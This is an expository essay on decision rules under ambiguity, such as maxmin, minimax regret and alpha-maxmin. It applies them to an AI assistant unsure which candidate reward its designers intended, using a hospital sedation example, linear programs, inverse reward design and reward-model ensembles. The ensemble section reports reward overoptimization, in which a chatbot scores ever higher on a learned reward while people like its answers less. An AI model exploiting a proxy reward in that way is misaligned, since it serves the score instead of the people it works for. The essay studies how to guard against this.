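In Ellsberg's urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, let $100 have utility 1 and $0 have utility 0. Suppose the chooser's probabilities for black range from l to h. The lowest expected utilities are 1/3 for bet I (red), l for bet II (black), 1 − h for bet III (red or yellow) and 2/3 for bet IV (black or yellow). So the chooser prefers I to II if l is below 1/3, and IV to III if h is above 1/3.

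The full range, from 0 to 2/3, meets both conditions, but so does a range from 0.32 to 0.35. The typical answers therefore show that a person's range extends to both sides of 1/3, but not how far. Similarly, an observer who sees the assistant choose C can infer only that its weights extend at least from 0.4 to 0.5.

### Whose weight set is it?

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the agent's preferences determine the weight set. Two comparisons would reveal the assistant's whole set. If it is indifferent between A and a sure 3, its lowest weight on R1 is 0.3, and if it is indifferent between B and a sure 3.2, its highest weight on R1 is 0.6.

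A designer works in the other direction, starting with a list of candidate rewards left by the training data, and perhaps a few limits on their probabilities, and asking what the agent should choose. The theorem doesn't justify putting every weighting of the candidates into the formula. As Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) point out in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, Gilboa and Schmeidler's model doesn't include the information a person has, so nothing in it ties W to that information. Someone with a small W might know a lot, or might know little and not be much bothered by that. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2004), in *Decision making with imprecise probabilistic information*, add that critics who dismiss the rule as extremely pessimistic often make the same mistake, by assuming that the set inferred from a person's choices equals the set given by the information.

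People's choices suggest that the two sets can differ a great deal. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the decisions of 154 people who each divided tokens between three accounts 50 times. Each account paid out in one of three states. The participants knew that one state had probability 1/3 and that the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in some unknown way. A person who took the worst case over everything they had been told would assign the whole 2/3 to whichever of those two states paid them less. In the best-fitting version of this model, people typically assigned that state only slightly more than half of the 2/3. For 45% of them, a model with a single probability of 1/3 for each state did better.

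Dembo and colleagues also show why such choices cannot identify the decision rule a person is using. Suppose two states have a combined probability of 2/3, and a person assigns three quarters of it, or 1/2, to the worse state. This person could be considering the full range of probabilities for that state, from 0 to 2/3, and weighting the worst case three times as heavily as the best. Or they could be considering a narrower range, from 1/6 to 1/2, and using only the worst case.

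### Starting from a given set

The 2008 paper by Gajdos and his co-authors rebuilds the theory starting from the agent's information. The agent ranks pairs (P, f), where P is the set of probability distributions that its information allows and f is an act. It can therefore compare a bet on a known urn with the same bet on an unknown one. Gajdos and his co-authors keep Gilboa and Schmeidler's main axioms and add two. The first applies when P contains a single distribution, and requires the agent to care only about the resulting chances of each outcome. The second, dominance, requires that if f is at least as good as g under each distribution in P taken alone, then f is at least as good as g given P as a whole.

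With these axioms, the agent takes the minimum expected utility over a selected set φ(P) that lies inside P. Dominance keeps out distributions that the information excludes, but φ(P) need not be all of P. If it is a single distribution, the agent maximizes expected utility. If it is all of P, the agent is as pessimistic as its information permits. Under one further axiom, one agent dislikes imprecise information more than another exactly when its selected sets always contain the other's. This comparison works even if the two agents have different attitudes to risk.

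A designer can therefore accept every axiom so far and still choose how pessimistic to make the agent. Requiring the full worst case takes a stronger assumption, proposed by the economist Tan Wang, that an agent always prefers more precise information, meaning a smaller set. In the 2004 paper, Gajdos and colleagues reply with an urn known to hold 1 white ball and 99 black ones. Its composition is known exactly, but anyone betting on white would sensibly choose an unknown urn instead. In the hospital example, Wang's assumption implies that an assistant committed to sedation should like learning that R2 is certainly true, and sedation therefore worthless, at least as much as remaining unsure. That seems wrong, and rejecting Wang's assumption removes the main argument for requiring the full worst case.

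Further axioms in the 2008 paper give a simple formula for the selected set. The agent shrinks P towards its centre by a fixed proportion, so that an act's score is

ε · (lowest expected utility over P) + (1 − ε) · (expected utility at the centre of P).

Ellsberg suggested a rule of this form in 1961. With ε = 0 it is expected utility, and with ε = 1 it is maximising the worst case in P. If the assistant knows nothing about the weights, P contains every possible set of weights, and its centre is equal weights. A then scores 5(1 − ε), B scores 4(1 − ε) and C scores 4, so the assistant chooses C whenever ε is above 0.2.

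An equal-weight centre depends on how the designers list the candidate rewards. Suppose they list two versions of the comfort reward that differ only in details irrelevant to this ward. Equal weights over the three candidates now put 2/3 on comfort, A's expected value at the centre rises from 5 to 6.67, and the assistant chooses C only if ε is above 0.4, twice the previous threshold. The full worst case avoids this problem because A still scores 0 however many versions of R1 are listed.

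An argument by Gajdos and colleagues implies that this immunity is hard to get in any other way. Suppose nothing is known about three candidates, and three bets each pay 1 point: one on the first candidate, one on the second, and one on either of the two. The chance of winning each bet could be anything from 0 to 1, so an agent that looks only at the possible chances of each outcome must give all three the same score, a. Every weighting in the selected set then puts at least a on the first candidate and at least a on the second, so the third bet scores at least 2a. Since it also scores a, a must be 0. The third bet can score 0 only if some selected weighting puts everything on the third candidate. By symmetry, the set also contains weightings that put everything on the first and on the second, and because it is convex, it contains every weighting in between. So within their model, an agent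 that ignores how the candidates are divided up has to use the full worst case.

The 2004 paper avoids this problem by having the designer supply the centre as well as the set P. The agent blends the worst case over P with the expected utility at this reference weighting, or *anchor*. Splitting R1 into two versions changes nothing if they share the weight that R1 had before. The anchor might come from the dominant scientific theory, or from an average of experts' opinions weighted by their reliability. For candidate rewards there may be no such source, because the training cases favour none of them. A designer who found equal weights arbitrary then still has to defend some weighting, although it determines only a share 1 − ε of each policy's score.

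## Computing worst-case policies over a set of rewards

The hospital example has three policies, so a reader can find the best worst case by reading down a column. Most planning problems have far too many policies to list. With only 20 situations and three actions in each, an agent has 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) policies, even if it never randomizes. When only the reward is uncertain, though, an agent can find the policy with the highest worst-case value without listing every policy.

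### A policy's value as a sum over visits

The standard model for planning over time is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, the probability p₀(s) of starting in situation s, and a reward r(s, a). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they come. A policy's value is the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

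Grouping that sum by situation and action, instead of by time, gives a simpler formula. Let μ(s, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes action a in situation s, where a visit at time t counts as γᵗ. Then

V = Σ μ(s, a) · r(s, a),

where the sum runs over all situations and actions. These *state-action frequencies* depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the reward, so a policy's value is linear in the reward. For example, its value under the average of R1 and R2 is the average of its values under each.

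The frequencies have to be consistent with one another, because an agent can only be in a situation if it started there or arrived from somewhere. For every situation s′,

Σ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · μ(s, a),

where the first sum runs over actions and the second over situations and actions. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the frequencies of some policy. To recover it, divide μ(s, a) by the total for situation s, which gives the probability of taking action a there.

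The hospital example fits this model if the assistant chooses a treatment every day. Suppose a day of sedation earns 1 point of comfort, a day of exercise earns 0.8 points of recovery, and a day of the moderate course earns 0.4 points of each. With γ = 0.9, the frequencies add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Sedating every day is worth 10 under R1 and 0 under R2, the same as policy A, and giving either of the other treatments every day matches the values of B and C.

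### The linear program

Suppose the candidate rewards are R₁ to R_K. The worst-case problem is to choose frequencies μ and a number t so as to

maximize t
subject to Σ μ(s, a) · Rᵢ(s, a) ≥ t for every candidate i,

with the frequencies non-negative and consistent. The largest possible t is the best worst-case value. The objective and all the constraints are linear, so this is a *linear program*, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. Each extra candidate adds only one constraint. To apply maxmin expected utility with a narrower weight set, an engineer can replace the candidates with the reward mixtures at the corners of that set.

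For the hospital, let a, b and c be the discounted days of sedation, exercise and moderate treatment. The program maximizes t subject to a + 0.4c ≥ t, 0.8b + 0.4c ≥ t and a + b + c = 10. The solution is a = 4.44, b = 5.56 and c = 0, which is worth 4.44 under both rewards. So the best worst-case policy sedates with probability 4/9 each day and otherwise prescribes exercise. It guarantees more than C, which guarantees only 4, because sedation and exercise each have value under the reward where the other has none. With equal weights, its average value is also 4.44, about 11% below the best average of 5, which A achieves. C's average is 20% below the best. A more realistic model would let yesterday's sedation limit today's exercise, which would change only the transition probabilities.

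*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sets out the general theory. If the set of rewards is closed and bounded, some optimal policy is *stationary*, meaning that its choice probabilities depend only on the current situation. The best policy may still depend on where the agent starts. Even if the set is infinite, the problem can be turned into a linear program as long as linear constraints define the set. This covers many of the feasible sets that Lazzati and Metelli describe, since feedback that one course of events is no better than another is a linear constraint on the reward.

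If the set is also convex, the order of choice doesn't matter:

max over policies of min over rewards = min over rewards of max over policies.

In the hospital example, the convex set contains every weighted average of R1 and R2. The least favourable average puts weight 4/9 on R1. Under this average, A and B are each worth 4.44, the most any policy can achieve, and C is worth 4. Designers can't simply train the assistant on that one averaged reward, because A is also optimal under it and has a worst-case value of 0.

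These results assume that the agent doesn't see its rewards while acting. In Grand-Clément's example, one action always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With γ = 0.9, tossing a coin every time has a value of 5. An agent that saw its first reward could then stick with the better action, for a value of 9.5. If the set of reward functions is convex, it also contains one that gives ½ for both actions, and then seeing rewards cannot improve the worst case. The assumption fits the hospital assistant, which can see whether a patient is comfortable but can't tell from anything it sees on the ward whether comfort was the goal.

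Ties are a practical problem because a poor policy can have the same worst case as a better one. Suppose the designers add a third candidate under which every policy is worth 0. A, B and C now all have a worst case of 0, and so does a policy worth 1 point under R1 and R2, although C is better under both. Grand-Clément proves that at least one worst-case optimum is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy is at least as good under every candidate and better under at least one. An engineer can find one by solving a second program that maximizes the sum of the values while holding the worst case at its best level.

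### When the transitions are uncertain too

If the agent is also unsure what its actions will do, the frequencies depend on the unknown transition probabilities, and a policy's value is no longer linear in all the uncertain quantities. Even with two possible sets of transition probabilities, finding the best worst-case policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

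Researchers usually avoid this difficulty by assuming *rectangularity*. In its common form, this means the unknown quantities in one situation don't limit those in another, so a planner can work out the worst case one situation at a time. Grand-Clément shows that the approach also works when both rewards and transitions are uncertain, if the set of possible expected rewards and transition probabilities is convex as well as rectangular. Convexity can fail when the reward depends on where an action leads. If the chance of reaching a place and the reward for reaching it rise together from 0 to 1, the expected reward at the halfway point is ¼, but a convex set would also have to include ½ there. With rewards of this kind, even calculating the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard in general.

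Rectangularity is also a poor description of candidate rewards. If the assistant sedates patients on one ward and gets them exercising on another, one ward benefits whichever of R1 and R2 is true. A rectangular set would also include a reward that counts only recovery on the first ward and only comfort on the second, and under that reward the plan would be worthless. Nothing about the two original candidates suggests such a reward. The linear program for uncertain rewards therefore has an advantage in not needing this assumption.

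### Minimax regret

The main alternative to worst-case value is minimax regret, which ranks each policy by its largest *regret*, the shortfall in value from the best policy for the same candidate reward.

| Policy | Values under R1, R2 | Lowest value | Regrets under R1, R2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 0 | 0, 8 | 8 |
| B | 0, 8 | 0 | 10, 0 | 10 |
| C | 4, 4 | 4 | 6, 4 | 6 |
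| Sedation 4/9, exercise 5/9 | 4.44, 4.44 | 4.44 | 5.56, 3.56 | 5.56 |
| Sedation 5/9, exercise 4/9 | 5.56, 3.56 | 3.56 | 4.44, 4.44 | 4.44 |

Worst-case value and minimax regret both select C from among A, B and C, but they disagree once the assistant can randomize. Worst-case value then favours exercise slightly, to equalize the two values, while minimax regret favours sedation slightly because more is at stake under R1.

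Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, preferred regret because it counts a low value against a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same reward. For example, the candidate under which everything is worth 0 makes A, B and C tie on worst-case value, but their regret under it is zero, so it doesn't affect the minimax-regret rule, which still selects C. A largest regret of 6 also guarantees that no other policy can beat the selected policy by more than 6 points, whichever candidate is true.

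Regan and Boutilier used both rules to choose which questions an agent should ask people. They generated 20 random decision processes with 10 situations and 5 actions, and gave the agent only upper and lower bounds on each of the 50 rewards. The agent could ask whether a particular reward was at least some number. The most successful version computed the minimax-regret policy, then asked about a reward that affected the value of that policy or its strongest rival. It found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. By the end, the total width of the bounds was still 67.8% of what it had been at the start, so the agent didn't need to resolve most of its uncertainty about the rewards.

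The versions that used worst-case value chose policies much further from the true optimum. After the first few questions, they even did worse on worst-case value, because they had asked less useful questions. In a second test, on allocating computing resources between two servers, the regret-based agent asked about 12% of the 900 rewards, compared with 68% for the agent that used worst-case value. These results are strong evidence for using regret when an agent can ask questions, but weaker evidence for using it when an agent has to act on what it already knows.

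One drawback of regret is that it can take more computation. This is not a problem for a short list of candidate rewards, because an engineer can find the best value under each one and then solve a linear program much like the one above. But Regan and Boutilier allowed rewards to lie anywhere within bounds, so they had to search repeatedly for the reward and rival policy that gave the current policy the most regret. They could solve only small problems exactly, although an approximation was much faster.

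The more fundamental drawback is that regret depends on which other policies are available. Suppose the assistant could also use policy E, a still heavier sedation worth 13 under R1 and −5 under R2. The largest regrets become 8 for A, 13 for B, 9 for C and 13 for E. Adding E changes the choice from C to A, even though the assistant doesn't choose E. A policy's worst-case value doesn't depend on the other policies, so maximizing it still selects C.

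Work on regret has continued mostly in problems where the transitions are also uncertain. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, argue that optimizing for the worst-case value often produces policies that do poorly in most possible scenarios, and that assuming the uncertainties are independent makes this worse because everything can then go wrong at once. They give an exact method for minimizing regret when the uncertainties are independent. For dependent uncertainties, their approximation lets the worst case change only every few steps, which is more accurate than letting it change at every step but takes more computation.

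A recent alternative is to prepare several policies. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers cases where the true model becomes known shortly before the agent acts, but someone has to approve or practise each policy in advance. Across six kinds of problem, including machine maintenance and disaster rescue, adding a second policy reduced the largest regret more than any later addition did, and in two of the six it eliminated regret.

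In the hospital, this would mean getting both A and B approved and asking the staff their goal before treatment starts. Regret would then be zero, compared with 6 for C. Two policies are obviously enough for two candidates, but the experiments had between 5 and 18 possible models, so a few policies can apparently cover many possibilities. Lutz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for a single policy. This doesn't conflict with the linear program for uncertain rewards, because their proof uses deterministic policies and transitions that differ between models.

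### Inverse reward design

In AI research, an early use of worst-case planning over rewards was inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. Their robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted, not as the goal itself. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. In their model, the probability of writing a reward w̃ when the true reward is w* is proportional to

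exp(β · true value, under w*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training),

where β measures how good the designer is at the job. Applying Bayes' rule to this gives probabilities for the possible true rewards. If the training environment contained no lava, a reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot cannot rule out either.

The team tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland, where the designer's reward covered grass, dirt and the target but not lava. A robot that took this reward literally drove through the lava, while one that combined inverse reward design with risk-averse planning went around it. In another test, two sensors that had always matched in training gave conflicting readings, with some squares registering as grass on one and as the target on the other. The literal robot went to those squares, and the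 cautious one went to a target that both sensors identified. Caution sacrificed little reward in these tests because the robot had another route or target, but it would sacrifice more on a ward where every treatment is bad under some candidate reward.

The result also depends on where the planner takes the minimum. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) notes that a planner can use the worst reward for each situation or for each whole course of events. A fixed schedule of sedation days and exercise days can be worth 4.44 under both R1 and R2, but if the planner takes the worst reward separately for each day, every day scores 0 and so does the schedule. Taking the minimum each day has the same flaw as rectangularity, because it assumes that the goal could change from day to day.

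### Ensembles of reward models

Chatbot developers face a related problem called *overoptimization*. As training continues, the chatbot's answers keep scoring higher on the learned reward model, but after a while people like them less. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this by training five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

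A much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, supplied the training labels and scored the final answers in place of human judges. In some runs the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. In one set of tests, a small chatbot wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question, and the program picked the one with the highest combined score. With clean labels, all three methods improved the final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model. With noisy labels the gain was up to about 75%, but only taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement prevented overoptimization, while averaging the scores did not.

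Coste and colleagues also trained the chatbot with reinforcement learning. The two cautious methods reduced overoptimization, and they prevented it when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality. They warn that using the lowest score can sometimes hurt performance, but in their reinforcement-learning tests it always matched or beat a single reward model on average quality.

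That doesn't show that the hospital assistant could be cautious without any downside. The five models differed only in their random seeds, so the cautious rules mainly guarded against noise, not against a mistake that all five shared. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites a finding that ensembles work better when their members are pretrained separately from different seeds. Its own method saves computation by having the members share most of one network, which probably makes them disagree less.

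Taking the lowest score for each answer is also more pessimistic than maxmin expected utility. If one reward model underrates the answer to one question and another model underrates the answer to a different question, the ensemble rule counts both low scores. Maxmin averages each model's scores over all questions and then takes the lowest average. The ensemble rule has still become a common baseline, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes both cautious methods in its experiments.

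### Worst cases over preferences

Recent work also applies the worst case directly to people's preferences, without a reward function. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) starts with estimates of how often people prefer one answer to another. These estimates can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no single reward function can represent. The method looks for a policy that does well against any rival policy and under any preferences within a chosen distance, or *radius*, of the estimates. The exact problem is hard because the radius limits all the comparisons jointly, so the paper solves an approximation and proves a bound on its error.

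Their first experiment used 60 artificial prompts with three possible answers each. The answers beat one another in a cycle, with one narrow margin of 1.5 to 4 percentage points and two wide ones of 25 to 40. The team trained cautious policies for radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and compared them with a standard method that treats the estimates as correct. When tested at the radius it was trained for, the cautious policy had a better worst case on all 60 prompts. It closed between 91% and 97% of the gap between the standard method and the best possible worst case.

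Too much caution hurt performance when the preferences stayed closer to the estimates. The policy trained for a radius of 0.4 did worse than the standard method on every prompt when tested at a radius of 0.05, and on three quarters of the prompts at 0.1. These tests also measured worst-case performance, so the cautious policy did worse even on the criterion it was trained for when the range of possible preferences was narrower than in training.

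In a second experiment, the team simulated three groups of readers, who preferred detailed, concise or balanced continuations of film reviews. The training estimates gave the groups equal influence, and the tests varied the mix. In every setting, readers preferred the cautious policy to the standard one under at least 76.6% of the mixes. When the mixes were close to equal, that share was 98.6% for the least cautious policy and 93.4% for the most cautious. Raising the level of caution therefore brought no benefit, even when the mix moved well beyond the smallest training radius.

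The last experiment fine-tuned a language model to summarize online posts, then asked three language models that had not taken part in training to compare the summaries. The cautious method won between 57.7% and 73.2% of comparisons in five of the six settings and tied in the sixth, at 49.2%. This is encouraging, but the cautious method also used a different kind of opponent during training, which may explain some of the improvement. No single radius was best for all three judges, so developers still have no clear way to decide how much caution to use.

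## Alpha-maxmin: weighting the worst case against the best

A rule that looks only at worst cases can reject a policy that is excellent under every candidate reward except one. Saghafian (2021), in *Ambiguous Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, quotes Savage's complaint from 1951 that worst-case choice is "ultrapessimistic". In the same year the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise, now called the *Hurwicz criterion*, which scores an option by

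α · (worst-case value) + (1 − α) · (best-case value),

where α is a number from 0 to 1. A higher α means more pessimism, although some papers attach α to the best case, which reverses the scale. *Alpha-maxmin expected utility* applies the same idea to a weight set W:

α · min over w in W of [w · V₁ + (1 − w) · V₂] + (1 − α) · max over w in W of [w · V₁ + (1 − w) · V₂].

When α = 1, the rule is maxmin expected utility. If the hospital assistant treats every weighting as admissible, policy A scores 10(1 − α), B scores 8(1 − α) and C scores 4, so the assistant chooses A when α is below 0.6 and C when α is above 0.6. If W contains only the weights from 0.3 to 0.6 on R1, A scores 6 − 3α and the assistant switches from A to C at α = 2/3 instead.

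The rule can describe people who avoid ambiguity in one bet and seek it in another. In *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion*, Hill (2021) gives the example of someone with α = 0.8 who thinks every composition of an unknown urn is possible. For a prize worth 1, this person values a bet on one colour from that urn at 0.2, which is less than the 0.5 offered by a known urn with two colours but more than the 0.1 offered by a known urn with ten.

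Alpha-maxmin satisfies all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except uncertainty aversion. Suppose there are three candidates and every weighting is admissible. One policy is worth 10 under the first candidate and 0 under the others, and another is worth 10 under the second and 0 under the others. Each scores 10(1 − α). An even mixture is worth 5, 5 and 0, so it scores 5(1 − α), which is worse than either policy alone for any α below 1.

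### Why choices do not reveal alpha

It is tempting to read W as how unsure an agent is and α as how much it dislikes being unsure. But choices alone usually cannot separate the two, as the token choices that Dembo and colleagues analysed already suggested. With two candidates, let W contain the weights on R1 from m − d to m + d. A policy's expected value then varies by d · |V₁ − V₂| on either side of its value at the midpoint m, so its score is

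(expected value at m) − (2α − 1) · d · |V₁ − V₂|.

Only m and the product (2α − 1) · d affect the ranking. An assistant with α = 1 and weights from 0.3 to 0.6 gives every policy the same score as an assistant with α = 0.75 and weights from 0.15 to 0.75. Both give A a score of 3 and B a score of 3.2.

At α = 0.5 the last term disappears, and the assistant maximizes expected value at the midpoint, however wide W is. With two candidates and every weighting admissible, this half-pessimistic rule gives the candidates equal weight.

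*Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2021) works out the trade-off for any finite number of states. Choices reveal whether α is above or below 0.5, but a range of values can still fit those choices, each with its own weight set. *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Hartmann, 2021) proves that the values of α that fit a given preference form a closed interval. For the assistant just described, the interval runs from 2/3 to 1. At 2/3 the weight set already runs from 0 to 0.9, and a lower α would require negative weights.

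The ambiguity matters once the agent learns something. Frick and colleagues give an example with three states, which carries over to three candidate rewards:

| | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on R1 (R2 and R3 share the rest equally) | 1/6 to 5/6 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| Score of a policy worth 10 under R1 and 0 otherwise | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Weight on R1 after ruling out R3 | 2/7 to 10/11 | 1/2 to 4/5 |
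| Score of the same policy afterwards | 4.42 | 5 |

The two descriptions imply the same choices at first, but after the agent applies Bayes' rule to every weighting, they imply different rankings of a sure 4.7 and the policy. Nobody could therefore predict the agent's later choices from its earlier ones, even knowing how it updates.

### Looking for evidence beyond ordinary choices

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, try to recover the set from preferences that hedging does not change. They call a preference for f over g *unambiguous* if it still holds after mixing both acts, in any proportion, with any third act. They prove that f is unambiguously preferred to g exactly when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every probability in a certain set. This set is unique, and they interpret it as the ambiguity the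 person perceives.

Every act's score must lie between its lowest and highest expected utility over that set, so the score is a weighted average of the two. The weights can differ from act to act, but two acts must have the same weights if their expected utilities rank the members of the set in the same order. Alpha-maxmin is the special case in which all acts have the same weights.

With finitely many states, that special case allows only α = 0 or α = 1, as Eichberger, Grant and colleagues show in *The α-MEU model*. Suppose there are two candidates. An assistant with α = 0.7 that admits every weighting then has the same preferences as one with α = 1 that admits only weights from 0.3 to 0.7. The method recovers the narrower set and so classifies the assistant as fully pessimistic. Eichberger and colleagues also give an example with infinitely many states where the axioms can hold, but it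 is little help to an agent with a short list of candidates.

Frick and colleagues add a second ranking. One ranking records what the agent chooses when it must choose, and the other records only uncontroversial comparisons, in which one act is at least as good as the other under every admissible weighting. Their main axiom, *security-potential dominance*, links the two by requiring the agent to rank f at least as high as g whenever f's lowest and highest expected values are both at least as high as g's. If every weighting is admissible, A's expected value ranges from 0 to 10, B's ranges from 0 to 8, and C's stays at 4. The agent must then rank A at least as high as B, but the axiom does not settle the choice between A and C.

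Together with standard axioms for each ranking, this condition implies alpha-maxmin with a unique weight set. It also makes α unique unless the agent finds every comparison uncontroversial. The paper suggests observing the second ranking in people by charging a small fee for the option to revise a choice later, since people who feel sure shouldn't want to pay.

Hill solves this by offering bets whose probabilities are stated only as a range, such as a bet on red from an urn of 100 red and blue balls with at least 25 of each. The experimenter looks for one that the person values the same as a bet on some event, and whose opposite they value the same as a bet against that event. The range of probabilities in that bet then gives the person's worst and best cases for the event. A bet on an urn whose mix is completely unknown separates the two descriptions of the assistant above, because with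 a prize worth 1, the bet scores 0.3 if α = 0.7 and 0 if α = 1.

This works only if people are as pessimistic about a stated range of probabilities as they are about their own uncertainty, which Hill assumes. It also fails at α = 0.5, because people then treat a bet with a stated range of probabilities like a bet with a single probability at the middle of that range.

Hartmann does not change the range of evidence and gives axioms for each value of α except 0.5. Testing the axioms requires choosing α first, so they can show that a value fits but not that it is the only one that does.

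A designer who writes down the candidate reward functions and the admissible weights on them has fixed the set, so α has a clear meaning inside the program. The identification problem returns if the designer wants to infer α from people's choices, or if an auditor can see only what the agent does.

### Alpha as a designer's dial

Even when α has a clear meaning, it is a poor way to control caution if there are more than two candidates. Suppose there are ten, with every weighting admissible. One policy is worth 9 under nine of them and 0 under the tenth. Another is worth 10 under one candidate and 0 under the other nine. Their scores are 9(1 − α) and 10(1 − α), so the assistant chooses the second policy at every α below 1, and the two tie at α = 1.

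Saghafian notes that Hurwicz and the economist Kenneth Arrow justified ignoring the candidates between the worst and the best by deriving it from four axioms for someone who is completely ignorant of the probabilities. Ignoring them also means that listing the same reward twice changes nothing. Gajdos and colleagues' argument implied that only the full worst case has this advantage in their model, but the argument doesn't apply to alpha-maxmin, which gives up uncertainty aversion. The axioms are too strong, though, for a designer who thinks that agreement among nine candidates is worth something.

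Because the rule also counts best cases, a single candidate reward function that assigns very high values can determine the choice. With α = 0.7 and every weighting admissible, A scores 3, B scores 2.4 and C scores 4, so the assistant chooses C. Now suppose the designers add R3, which rewards a quiet ward, because quiet wards also correlated with recovery in the training cases. Under R3, heavy sedation is worth 40, exercise 0 and the moderate course 4.

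| Policy | R1 | R2 | R3 | Score without R3 | Score with R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 40 | 3 | 12 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The assistant switches to heavy sedation without any new evidence for it, and would choose C again only if α were above 0.9. Maxmin still chooses C here, but it has the opposite weakness, because a candidate that gives C a very low value can make it reject C. When α is strictly between 0 and 1, the assistant is vulnerable to both kinds of candidate.

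Capping R3's weight at 1% lowers A's best case from 40 to 10.3 and its score to 3.09, so C wins again. But the designers then need a reason for the cap, and they turned to these rules because they lacked good grounds for choosing weights.

Even without an extravagant candidate, a low α can lead an agent to gamble on a favourable reading of the goal. Suppose a robot, like the one in Lavaland, never encountered lava in training, and its candidate rewards assign a lava square values from −10 to 10. With α = 1 the square scores −10 and the robot avoids it. With α = 0.5 it scores 0, so the robot treats lava like bare ground. With α = 0.4 it scores 2, and the robot will go out of its way to drive through lava. A planner that searches through many policies makes such gambles more likely, because it has more chances to find a policy that scores highly under some mistaken candidate.

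A designer who raises α in small steps might also see no effect for many steps and then a large change in the treatment plan. If the assistant can choose a treatment each day, it sedates every day when α is below 5/9. Just above 5/9, it sedates on only 4/9 of days and prescribes exercise on the rest. Further increases in α change nothing. Alpha-maxmin still allows linear programming. An engineer solves one program for each candidate, treating that candidate as the best case, and keeps the best solution.

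Ellsberg suggested blending the worst case with a central weighting, which gives some of the same flexibility without crediting the best case. With two candidates and every weighting admissible, the blend makes the same choices as alpha-maxmin when ε = 2α − 1, so its threshold of 0.2 for choosing C corresponds to an α of 0.6. With more candidates the rules differ, because the central weighting counts all of them. The blend requires the designer to defend that weighting, but it allows R3 a small influence instead of all or none. Smooth ambiguity and variational preferences offer other ways to adjust caution.

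### Experiments that vary alpha

The clearest experiments concern uncertainty about what actions will do, not about which reward is right. Saghafian studied kidney transplant patients at the Mayo Clinic who were at risk of developing diabetes after the operation. Doctors give tacrolimus to prevent organ rejection, but high doses raise the risk of diabetes, which they may treat with insulin. The records omit factors that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, so several causal models fit the data but predict different results for untried treatments. Candidate rewards that match in training but differ on a new ward pose a similar problem.

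Saghafian developed two learning methods based on alpha-maxmin and applied them to more than 63,000 observations. One calculates a treatment plan's value under every causal model and then blends the worst and best values. The other blends the estimates earlier in the calculation. The estimated improvement over the doctors' actual treatment ranged from 10% to 42% for the late-blending method and from 10% to 32% for the early-blending one, depending on α. These ranges are hard to interpret because α is also used to estimate how good a plan is.

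In simulations, Saghafian compared each method with an imaginary decision-maker who knew the true model and the best plan under it. The loss relative to this decision-maker was smallest at intermediate values of α, which Saghafian takes as a reason to avoid both extremes. But the loss stayed below 0.6% at every α, so the choice of α hardly mattered in these simulations.

Saghafian also suggests tuning α for the best performance, which is possible in a simulation where the true model is known. For uncertain rewards, a designer could simulate one world where R1 is true and another where R2 is true. But the best overall α would depend on how often each world occurred, so the designer would again be choosing weights for the two rewards.

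*Feeling Optimistic?* (Beard, Butts and Gu, 2023) tested a planner on a simulated boat with a broken rudder. The boat had to reach a goal on a 40-by-40 grid while the wind shifted and reefs lined the edges. The planner could try only 500 simulated moves before deciding, too few to estimate the effects of its actions accurately. The team compared it with a standard planner that ignores ambiguity, over 500 trials with random starting points and goals.

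Planners with moderate attitudes to ambiguity earned up to about 10% more reward than the standard planner. The fully cautious planner almost completely avoided the reefs but could earn significantly less, and the fully optimistic one took unnecessary risks. But another worst-case planner, which represented its uncertainty differently, often got stuck in the reefs. Beard and colleagues suspect that its models were too uninformative when the wind could change so much.

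Optimism helped partly because the more optimistic boats explored unfamiliar areas and learned what was there. The hospital assistant would not get that benefit, because it wouldn't learn whether comfort was the goal by trying a treatment.

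## Smooth ambiguity: averaging with extra weight on bad candidates

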